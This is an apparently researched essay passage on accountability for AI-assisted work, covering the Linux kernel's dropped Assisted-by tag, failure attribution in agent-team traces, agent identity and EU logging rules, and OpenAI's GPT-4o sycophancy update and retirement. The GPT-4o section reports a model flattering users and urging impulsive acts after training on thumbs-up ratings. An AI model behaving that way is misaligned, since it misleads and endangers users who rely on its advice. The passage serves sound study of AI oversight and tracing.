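
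Almost nobody defended naming the model version in the tag. On July 3 Pinchart wrote that, unless he had missed something, no one in the discussion had expressed interest in keeping the agent's name and model. Ts'o added a practical reason to drop them, since some developers used unreleased models whose names were not public. Nobody seems to have argued for using the tag to find other patches by a faulty version. The maintainers were thinking mainly about how to review the next patch, and the exact version helps little with that unless somebody has already studied how it fails.

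### From a shorter tag to none

The project adopted the short tag first. On July 22, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, reposted Brauner's patch because he did not think it was his role to set such a policy and wanted to be sure of a consensus. He also asked whether the change would satisfy at least one maintainer who had been stripping the tags from patches before applying them. Hildenbrand and Chehab replied favorably. A copy of the policy from September 7 has "Assisted-by: LLM" in place of the agent and version, so the project made the change between those dates.

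That same day Constantin (2026) suggested in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the tag could settle whether AI was to blame for an unusually large test release. Contributors were not using the tag consistently, so it could not answer that question. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), drawing on LWN's count, reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test release carried the tag, about 10 percent. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90 percent of contributors now used language models.

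Airlie's guess is about people rather than patches, so it does not give the share of missing tags. If models helped with half of the changes, or about 9,270, the tag marked one in five of those. A maintainer searching for the work of a faulty version would then have missed most of it, even if every tag had still included the version.

The leading maintainers met again in Prague on October 8 and agreed to abandon the tag. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others had stayed silent for fear of a backlash. Torvalds thought many were ashamed to admit using the tools, and worried that a compulsory tag might discourage people from using them. Corbet told the meeting that the project should either enforce the requirement or drop it. Enforcement would have been difficult because a contributor who omitted the tag could deny having used a model, as Vlastimil Babka had observed in a July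 message quoted by Stoakes (2026).

Torvalds (2026) partly foresaw this in January, when he dismissed writing rules against low-quality AI patches because their senders would not label them. He said that "the documentation is for good actors", but the summer's figures suggest that many good actors did not label their patches either.

Levin posted the removal patch the day after the meeting. Kroah-Hartman now supported it, but no one had merged it by October 16, when Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) appeared. By November 5, the official version of the policy had no section on attribution and its bug-fixing procedure no longer included adding the tag, so the removal must have been merged between those dates. The ban on AI signatures and the human submitter's four duties did not change.

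The maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and attendees at the summit suggested explaining this in the cover letter. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also asks contributors to be open about the origin of their work. A cover letter reaches reviewers when they need it and has room for detail, but it does not normally become part of the code's permanent history. The mailing list's archive preserves it, but searching thousands of differently worded letters is slow and unreliable.

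LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, raises the related objection that if the kernel gets worse, nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-generated code was the cause. This loss is real but smaller than it sounds, because tags on a tenth of the patches could not have shown the cause either. The untagged patches would have been a mixture of human code and undisclosed AI code, so comparing them with patches from people who admit to using AI would not have isolated the effect of AI.

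### What a signature can do

The kernel's rule puts the consequences of a bug on someone who will still be there when it appears. Many contributors send patches for years, often as part of their jobs, and a maintainer who has caught one of them submitting unread code will treat that person's next patch differently. In the earlier calculation of when honesty is worthwhile, such a contributor has a d close to 1, while someone who plans to leave after getting one patch accepted has a much lower d. But a maintainer, who expects to stay, must also sign that person's patch before it can go any further.

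The signature also gives the maintainers someone to question. Under the guidelines on generated content, contributors should understand their entire submission and be prepared to answer review comments. Torvalds defended the removal of the tag on the same ground. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) quotes him as expecting people to "understand what they are doing", whichever tools they use. Maintainers can expose a contributor who does not understand the patch by asking a few good questions, though less reliably now that the contributor can use a model to answer them.

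Corbet described part of the kernel's review process as an "are you serious?" test, because maintainers have long worried that a contributor will not stay to look after the code once it is accepted. He fears that someone who submits a large amount of machine-generated code will be neither able nor motivated to fix it, because they did not write it and probably did not understand it. Staying with the project is of limited use if the contributor never understood the code.

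A developer's record of careful patches used to be good evidence about their next one, because the same person would write it. If a model writes the next one, the record is mainly evidence of how carefully the developer reviews, which is a different skill from writing code. At the Prague summit, Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag. Arnd Bergmann said he would find it handy for deciding whom to spend time helping. Like Shambaugh, he wanted to help people who would learn from it.

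### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the main objection to this arrangement in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. One of her cases is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the blame fell on them, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

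A kernel contributor has more control than those pilots did, because there is no emergency and a contributor who does not understand a patch can decline to send it. It is largely fair to blame a volunteer for a bug in code they generated and signed without reading.

The objection is stronger for people who cannot set their own pace. Corbet noted in 2025 that companies were already pushing their developers to use these tools. If it takes 15 minutes to review a patch properly, a developer who writes three patches a day needs 45 minutes to recheck them before signing. If an agent produces 40 patches a day and the employer expects the developer to submit them all, proper review would take ten hours. The developer will sign some of them after a glance, and those signatures will look exactly like the others. The kernel's history will show the employee's name, even though the employer chose the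 tool and the quota.

Maintainers also have little control over how much work arrives. Linux 7.3 included a record 18,533 changes, not counting submissions that maintainers read and rejected. The kernel's procedure for AI-assisted bug fixing includes the complaint that maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". These are signs of strain, but nobody has shown how much of the extra work comes from AI.

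The project has responded by using more AI. A review bot called Sashiko now comments on patches on many of the kernel's mailing lists. *Citation Needed* (Tabba, 2026), a conference talk proposal by a Google engineer, says that the bot finds real bugs but also reports nonexistent ones in difficult parts of the kernel. Some false reports are so plausible that a maintainer must spend time disproving them, and Tabba considers such a report worse than a missed bug. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that in August the developer Jakub Kicinski announced funding to review patches with Meta's models. The system runs several models on each patch to filter out false findings. If this works, it will reduce the burden on the people who sign off on patches. It may also tempt them to sign off based on a review they did not do.

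In October, Torvalds himself worked under this arrangement when he posted ten patches to speed up the reading of files that many processors share. Anthropic's Claude Code had written the implementation, tests and first documentation under his direction, and had reviewed the code, while he ran the benchmarks. Other developers then found a race condition, an error that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. Torvalds handed further work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same bottleneck before, so the work passed from one named person to another. Human authors make such errors too, so the episode is weak evidence about Claude. But the person with the most authority in the project had not caught this one before posting, and it was found only in public review.

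Removing the version tag shifts somewhat more of the blame for a model's mistakes onto the developers who sign the patches. Suppose ten developers each sign a patch containing the same mistake, all made by one model version. If the patches don't name the version, the kernel's history seems to show ten careless people. A maintainer who could see the version might notice the common source and warn everyone who uses it. Each developer would still be at fault for failing to catch the mistake, but the company that trained the model would also have something to explain. The tag as people actually used it would rarely have revealed such a pattern, which is the best argument for dropping it. A tag that the tools added automatically might have done better, although contributors could still have deleted it.

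### Credit for AI work

A signature on a patch brings credit as well as blame, and mathematicians are arguing about who should get the credit for AI work. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) describes the rival conventions. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

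The Leiden rule is close to the kernel's, since both have a person who can be questioned put their name to the work. OpenAI's practice also names a party that can answer questions and has a reputation to lose, the company, though readers may not learn who inside it understood the proof. Anthropic's practice states most directly where the mathematics came from, but it is open to Brauner's complaint about free advertising because the author's name is a product name.

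This disagreement matters less in mathematics than in kernel development. When a computer has checked every step of a proof, readers can accept it without relying on the author's reputation, whereas kernel code rarely comes with a proof that it is safe. But mathematical papers also need someone to explain the ideas, credit earlier work and correct the text. A reader who finds that a paper by Claude has overlooked an earlier result can ask Claude about it, but has to write to Anthropic to get the paper changed.

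## Tracing a failure through the logs of an agent team

A kernel maintainer who finds a bug can write to the person who signed the patch. But when a team of agents does a job inside a company, one employee may have started it without anyone following the steps, so anyone investigating a failure has to work from a record. A trace is a log that links each action in a task to the instance, model version, instructions and authority behind it. With a detailed trace, a manager can answer many of the questions they would otherwise ask the worker.

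### What a trace has to record

| Question a manager might ask | Field that answers it |
|---|---|
| Who did this? | Instance identifier |
| Who gave you the job? | Parent instance |
| Who else would probably make the same mistake? | Model version |
| What were you told, and what did you have in front of you? | Instructions and other inputs |
| What did you do, and what came back? | Tool calls and their results |
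| How did you get into the system? | Credential |
| On whose authority? | Delegating principal |

A credential is the key or token that gives a program access to a system. The delegating principal is the person or organization whose authority the instance was using at the time.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, warn against conflating the identity of a model, a configured agent, a running process and the authority delegated to it. Thousands of processes may run the same configuration at once, so the configuration's name doesn't show which of them made a particular purchase. A certificate issued to a single process does identify the purchaser, but it doesn't guarantee what that process will do next.

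An agent that delegates part of a task should also pass on no more than its own permissions, so that no sub-agent can do anything the human at the top did not allow. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking delegated permissions across several handoffs. According to a figure they cite, 45.6 percent of organizations run agents on shared keys. If three agents each query a database with the same key, the database's logs will show three queries from one caller.

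### A wrong figure in six steps

Suppose a logistics manager asks a team of agents how much the company paid for delivery per order shipped in September. One agent, the orchestrator, divides the work between a researcher, which finds the numbers, and a coder, which does the calculation. The right answer is €8.40, but the team reports €7.00. In the abridged trace below, all three instances run the same model version and act on the manager's authority.

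| Step | Instance (parent) | Input | Action and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator O-17 (none) | The manager's question | Starts R-40 and asks it for September's delivery cost and number of orders shipped |
| 2 | Researcher R-40 (O-17) | O-17's request | Queries the sales database with a read-only credential. Result: 12,000 orders placed, 10,000 orders shipped, delivery cost €84,000 |
| 3 | Researcher R-40 (O-17) | The database result | Reports a cost of €84,000 and 12,000 orders |
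| 4 | Orchestrator O-17 (none) | R-40's report | Starts C-8 and tells it to divide 84,000 by 12,000 and add the answer to the monthly report |
| 5 | Coder C-8 (O-17) | O-17's request | Writes €7.00 in the report, using a credential for that file only |
| 6 | Orchestrator O-17 (none) | C-8's answer and a standing instruction to check figures against the question | Tells the manager €7.00 |

The mistake came at step 3, when the researcher reported the number of orders placed instead of the number shipped. The wrong answer first appears at step 5, but the coder correctly divided the numbers it received.

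Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define this step as the earliest decisive error in a failed run. A step is a decisive error if replacing its action with a correct one would make the run succeed, with every earlier step unchanged and the later steps following from the change.

If the researcher's report at step 3 is corrected, the coder divides by 10,000 and the manager gets the correct figure of €8.40. The orchestrator could also have corrected the result at step 4 or step 6 by asking which orders the 12,000 referred to. Those steps come later, so the researcher's report is the decisive error.

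Suppose the log had kept only what each agent wrote, without the inputs or the database result. An investigator would see the researcher report 12,000 orders, but could not tell whether it had misread the table, the table was wrong, or the orchestrator had asked for the wrong number. Zhang and colleagues' collection of failed runs has this weakness. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed the collection in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* and concluded that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21 percent of its failures from the outputs alone.

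Choosing the earliest step is a convention, and the blame can fall on a different agent under another one. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, Chen and colleagues blame that agent, because the run could still have recovered until then. Under their rule, the decisive error is the orchestrator's failed check at step 6. The operator would want to know about both steps, since a clearer instruction to the researcher and a stricter check would each prevent a repeat.

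Some failures have no single decisive step. If the coder had also made its own mistake, and repeated it after someone corrected the researcher's report, the answer would still be wrong. *VERSE* (2026), a paper on improving the software around agents, gives some idea of how faults combine. It describes an experiment that injected faults into runs that had originally succeeded. Two faults together made 81 percent of the runs fail, more than either fault did alone.

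### How well models find the error

Reading traces by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 runs in which 127 agent teams failed to answer practical questions that required web searches and other tools. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, and people designed the other. Three experts spent 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run, labeling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels, and they settled those by discussion.

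Zhang and colleagues then tested three methods to see whether a language model, GPT-4o, could reproduce the labels. In the all-at-once method, the model read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first that seemed mistaken. In binary search, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this with the chosen half until one step remained.

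The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent and 14.2 percent for identifying the step, but these figures come from different methods. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent, presumably because the model could compare what all the agents had done. However, it found the right step only about 9 percent of the time, worse than guessing (about 12 percent). Reading step by step found the right step 14.2 percent of the time, but identified the right agent in only about a third of runs. On the longest logs, roughly 90 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy in finding the right step.

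The results were more useful in aggregate. For the human-designed team, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures. An operator could use that finding to decide which agent to improve, though it would be unfair to blame the browsing agent for any particular failure on the same evidence.

Accuracy has since risen a great deal. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept GPT-4o as the judge but had it trace how information passed from step to step before deciding where the error occurred. Their method found the exact step in 50 percent of the runs by algorithm-built teams and 33 percent of the runs by the human-designed team, or about 45 percent overall. Because the judge was the same as in 2025, most of this gain must come from the method.

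*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did better still, identifying the responsible agent in 72.3 percent of runs and the faulty step in 52.7 percent. With the same underlying model, GLM-5.2, the best of the three original methods found the step in 31.5 percent of runs. DeFA links each step to the earlier steps whose content it used, marks the steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and traces the effects of each marked step forward. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, and a second agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* when comparing two lists, so the team answered five instead of six. DeFA correctly identified the comparison, not the final answer, as the source of the error, much as an investigator should hold the researcher responsible in the delivery example, not the coder.

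At these accuracy rates, the methods can help a developer decide where to look first, but they are too unreliable for automatic penalties. If an operator rewrote an agent's instructions every time the best method attributed a failure to that agent, more than a quarter of the rewrites would go to the wrong agent.

Deng and colleagues' system scored much higher on 300 text runs from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, with 85.4 percent for the agent and 80.3 percent for the step. But the all-at-once method also found the step in 70 percent of the new runs, up from 18 percent of the original runs with GLM-5.2. The difference probably comes from how the datasets were made. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the makers of Who&When Pro inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept those that then failed. This makes the labels dependable, but an inserted error may not resemble one an agent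 makes by itself. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the dataset that let simple predictors match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing steps. The lower scores on the original dataset are therefore a better guide to natural failures.

A fuller log can help as much as a better method. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs with complete inputs, tool records and descriptions of each agent's setup. A model that could search all of this found the decisive step in 30 percent of runs, compared with 17 percent without the inputs and setup descriptions. The human experts did not fully agree on the decisive step at first. Their agreement score was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of a model's apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements about blame.

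### Running the failure again

Whether an error was decisive depends on what would have happened without it, which a log doesn't record. Zhang and colleagues' experts estimated this by reading the log, as do the models in the two newer methods. An investigator can test it directly with a replay, which means restoring everything to its state just before a step, substituting a correct action, and letting the agents carry on.

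Restoring the state is harder than it sounds, even when no model is involved. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-ran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They made no new calls to a model, so the agent's choices could not vary. Under the reconstructed original settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and final verdict. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched.

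Most of the mismatches under the original settings did not matter. In 25 of the 29, the printed text differed because login tokens had different expiry times, and 24 of those runs still reached the same verdict and made the same database changes as the original. The other four are more worrying, because their output and verdict matched the original but their stored data did not. An investigator who compared only what the agents printed would have accepted those four as faithful.

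A reconstruction that passes every check can still behave differently later. Liu and Lu had two such reconstructions of one run that set the random numbers differently. In each, they logged out and then tried to add a playlist with an earlier login token. This worked in one, but in the other the app refused the token because it happened to be identical to the one they had just canceled.

A replay must also undo the error's effects outside the log. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) makes this point about tests that correct only the history an agent reads. In the purchasing example, an investigator might edit the log to show an order for 400 pieces while the 400 boxes remained on order. The agent would then face a combination of history and facts that could not have arisen, and the investigator would learn little about the original mistake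 from its behavior.

The agents also vary from one run to the next, so a success after a correction may be luck. Canale and Soulis (2026) controlled for this in *ReplayRCA* with a placebo. They simulated the back office of an online retailer, restored each failed run to the step that a diagnosing model had chosen, and made the single change it proposed. The original agent then continued from there five times. For the placebo, they restarted the agent five times from the same step with its original action, and subtracted that success rate from the rate with the change.

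As a placebo, Canale and Soulis restarted runs from a random step with nothing corrected, and 27.7 percent of the restarts succeeded. An agent with that chance of recovering by itself will succeed at least once in five attempts about 80 percent of the time, so one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked. After subtracting the placebo success rate, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures. Five of those failures could not be repaired by any of the models.

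Replay can also show that a run can be repaired at more than one step. One of the retailer's agents failed because an email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the diagnosing models rewrote the email at step 43, and in each case at least four of the five continuations succeeded. Two others made the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five continuations succeeded. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed, although three of the five uncorrected restarts from that step had succeeded.

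Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, step 34 is the stronger candidate for the decisive error because it came earlier, but the best place for a repair was step 43. Canale and Soulis accept that their score measures where an intervention works, which may not be where the failure began. A developer cares most about the repair, while a court dividing damages between two companies whose agents were involved would care more about the origin.

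### Identifying one instance

The agents in the delivery example belong to one company, which can number them as it likes. Once agents deal with other companies' systems, those systems need a way to recognize them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving instances agent IDs, similar to a product's serial number or an aircraft's tail number. An ID would contain a unique identifier and could include certificates describing the agent. It could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them, which would help when someone divides a harmful job among several agents. The access tokens that websites now issue cannot identify an agent across companies, because each works with only one service.

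Chan and colleagues treat the link to a responsible person or company as a separate step, which they call identity binding. Someone verifies the identity of that person or company, then ties it to the instance or its actions. A legal proposal for algorithmic corporations calls such a tie to a human a thin identity. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when someone has a legal claim, much as internet providers give investigators information about their customers.

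Such an intermediary could have helped Shambaugh find MJ Rathbun's operator only if GitHub or the company hosting the blog had required an ID before letting the agent post. The operator had made an effort to stay anonymous and would very likely not have joined the scheme voluntarily.

In November 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed part of this problem at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of two working groups, one on delegated access and one on the identity of running software. Participants talked about how existing standards have been imprecise about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one instance of it.

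The two kinds of identifier have different uses. If the company learns that its researcher software often confuses orders placed with orders shipped, it needs the software's identity to find every report that may be wrong. It needs the instance's identity to find out who asked for a single suspicious query or to cancel a single stolen credential.

Flanagan adds that neither identifier shows whether an agent has permission for what it is asking to do. A service can often check the permission without learning who gave it. The meeting also included an exploratory session on recording delegation and tracing agents' interactions, so there is interest in a standard, but writing one will take time and companies will take longer to adopt it.

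### Logging duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include many AI systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and let both the provider and the company using the system monitor how it works.

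Providers must retain the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for organizations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change these periods.

None of these duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. The law postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including the logging duties. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were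 not ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026.

Article 12 specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. *Article 12 record keeping* lists these fields as the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result, whom an investigator could question. For other high-risk systems, the Act states only what the logs are for, so it is unclear whether a log must name the parent instance or the delegating principal.

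*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs do not satisfy the Act in high-risk work that people and AI share. These logs cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions, but many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what, or from a person not providing oversight that others relied on. The paper is persuasive about what investigators need, but it is unclear whether regulators will interpret Article 12 as requiring it.

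The Act would probably not cover the delivery team, because calculating shipping costs is not a high-risk use. Six months is also a short time to keep logs when faults surface slowly. The Linux kernel keeps its sign-offs indefinitely, and a maintainer may need to look one up years after the patch.

### Questioning a copy

An investigator can give the delivery trace to a new instance of the same model version and ask why the researcher reported 12,000 orders. The new instance might give a plausible explanation, such as that the researcher took the first number in the table. But it did not do the original work, so it cannot supply facts missing from the log, as the purchasing clerk could by remembering the supplier's form.

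A model asked to diagnose a failure may also change its answer if the investigator asks again. When Canale and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna diagnose the same 62 failures a second time, it chose the same step as before in 74 percent of them. A manager can ask a human witness why their story changed, but the model's second diagnosis comes from a separate instance that has no memory of the first.

New instances are more useful for repeating the situation. The investigator could start a hundred of them at step 3, each with exactly the input the researcher had, and count how many report the orders placed. If 40 do, the table or the request is misleading and the operator should change it. If only one does, the mistake was rare, and rewriting the instructions might cause more trouble than it prevents.

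The test works only if the log contains the full input and the developer still offers the model version. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes checking in advance whether the recorded evidence is enough for a replay. An operator could then find missing fields before needing them to trace a failure.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends first ruling out a fault in the test or the surrounding system, then treating an automated attribution as a proposal and having a human decide what the evidence means and sign the finding. This is sensible while the best automated method fails to identify the exact step responsible nearly half the time. It also gives the finding an author who can defend it, much as the kernel's rule does for a patch.

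### The privacy cost

The details that make a trace useful are often private. When Chen and colleagues removed the descriptions of the agents' setup from the logs, accuracy in finding the step fell from 30 to 23 percent, and when they removed the inputs instead, to 19 percent. The inputs include the user's request and the documents and messages the agents received while carrying it out.

Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. These instructions reveal the illness, the budget and the plan to leave, while a browsing history would show only visits to airline websites. Neither the airline nor the payment company needs all of that information, but anyone who could link the agent's dealings with different services might piece it together.

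Agent IDs would make such links easier to draw. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked activity records could show attackers which users are worth targeting and which websites their agents visit, where the attackers could then plant malicious instructions. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some uses of agents should not require identity binding.

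The operator could limit the damage by keeping the full trace and giving outsiders only an instance identifier, which a court or trusted intermediary could later match to the trace. But the operator may also have the most reason to get rid of this evidence, as in the matplotlib case.

Using a new identifier for each task would also protect users, because services could not combine their records to track one person's agent. An investigator could still trace a single failure if the operator had kept a list of which identifier belonged to which task. But clients could not tell whether an agent asking for work today was the one that served them well last month. A public register of agents' reputations, such as ERC-8004, therefore needs identifiers that persist across tasks.

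## GPT-4o: records and relationships attached to a model version

The name of a model version is an identifier that already persists across tasks. Every instance that runs the same weights shares the name, so anyone can pool evidence about the version from all of them, and a daily user can learn how it behaves. But the developer decides which weights run under the name and for how long. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Over the next two years, while many people relied on the model, OpenAI changed it, removed it, brought it back and then retired it from ChatGPT.

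### The update of April 2025

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes it endorsing harmful statements.

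OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's configuration by revising the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began changing the model version itself by restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours.

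ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the update. A human adviser who starts flattering people harms only their own clients, but this update reached everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT within two days. The correction reached them almost as fast.

The flattery came partly from users' ratings. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

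A developer can change how later instances of a model behave by training on a record of past conduct, even though reprimanding the weights would be useless. This doesn't require any instance to care about its reputation. But training on ratings encourages whatever the raters like, and people often like answers that agree with them.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' positive reaction, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

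OpenAI explained its conduct, admitted a mistake and promised to treat behavioral problems as grounds for blocking a launch, which is more than MJ Rathbun's operator did. But no forum could require or check any of this. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on the company's own discussion site, a user asked when people would actually understand how the model differed from day to day, and complained that "There's no accountability". OpenAI conceded part of the point, acknowledging that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that it had included too little in its release notes.

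### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as creative ideation to a new model, and had said they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

The reprieve lasted about six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models had better personalities and more support for creative work, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates demand if it counts free users, who could not choose the model. Even so, 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people. Some of them campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o. MIT Sloan Management Review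 Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* reported that the campaign also raised concerns about accessibility.

Users had 15 days' notice. When OpenAI announced further retirements that May, it gave 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. Longer notice lets people test a replacement before they need it, but gives them no say in the decision.

Users kept much of what they had built around GPT-4o after it was retired from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, old conversations continued with newer models by default. Custom GPTs, assistants that users set up with their own instructions, moved automatically to the closest newer model, though business customers could keep using GPT-4o in theirs until April 3. A custom GPT could therefore keep its name and instructions while its weights changed, as MJ Rathbun did when its operator rotated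 models. GPT-4o also remained available through the API, which programmers use to build models into their own software, so its weights were still in use after most users' relationships with it had ended.

### What users had come to trust

The people who wanted GPT-4o back had apparently come to know how it wrote and responded, which came largely from its weights. They could learn its tone and weak points over months, although no instance they talked to had existed the day before.

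Some users objected to GPT-4o's retirement even though their old conversations carried over to the newer models, which is some evidence that they were attached to the version and not only to their shared history. This does not prove that they trusted GPT-4o in Rousseau's sense of accepting vulnerability, since some may simply have liked its prose. But OpenAI had already found in 2025 that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and a person who acts on such advice is vulnerable to it.

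This trust was one-sided. In the survey of project managers, the prospect of working together again was the best predictor of trust in a teammate's benevolence. Users could keep working with GPT-4o only as long as OpenAI kept it running. A user who counted on having the same model next month was therefore also trusting OpenAI, knowingly or not, to leave the weights unchanged and keep the model available.

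Trust also makes an unannounced change more dangerous. If people who trust each other stop checking on each other, as Holmes suggested, the users who had had the best experiences with GPT-4o were probably the least likely to question its advice on April 25. A human friend can also become a flatterer, but rarely overnight or with everyone at once.

Withdrawing a version affects every relationship with it at once. When the purchasing clerk leaves, her manager loses a trusted colleague, but managers elsewhere keep theirs. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, no user could turn to another instance of it in ChatGPT. Withdrawal was a well-targeted response to misconduct in April 2025 because every instance had the same fault. The 2026 retirement was not a response to misconduct by the model or by the users who lost it.

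### Three thousand clean tasks

For prediction, a version's record can be much better than a person's. Suppose a version has completed n tasks without a failure, and that each task had the same probability p of failing, whatever happened in the others. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5 percent:

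(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, known as the rule of three. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the bound is 0.1 percent. If the true rate were higher, such a run would happen less than one time in twenty.

A thousand instances can complete those 3,000 tasks by doing three each, perhaps in a few minutes. A clerk who places ten orders a day needs 300 working days, more than a year, to do as many. By then she has learned the suppliers' habits or grown bored, so her first hundred orders are a poor guide to her next one. A version's weights do not change with experience, so its oldest results are as relevant as its newest if everything else stays the same.

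The bound is less reassuring when the tasks are many or the harm is severe. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, a company that places 50,000 orders a year could still see 50 failures. To show that a disastrous error happens less than once in a million tasks, it would need three million tasks without one. A single failure among the 3,000 tasks would raise the bound to about 0.16 percent.

Somebody also has to recognize a failure when it happens. If the company's checks catch only half of the bad orders, a clean record of 3,000 orders supports an upper bound of 0.2 percent on the failure rate instead of 0.1. The problem was more serious in OpenAI's tests before the April update, which did not count sycophancy among the failures.

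### When one flaw is everywhere

The rule of three assumes that the tasks are independent, and tasks done by copies of one model often are not. If a company gives the same three order forms to each of its thousand instances, it has 3,000 results but has tested the version on only three forms. The instances may vary a little in how they respond, but reading one form correctly every time is almost no evidence that they will read a different form correctly.

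A less extreme case shows how quickly the evidence shrinks. Suppose the 3,000 tasks come in 30 batches of 100 similar forms. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent tasks as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the size of a batch and ρ is the correlation between results in the same batch, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 tasks are worth about 59 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 percent to roughly 5 percent.

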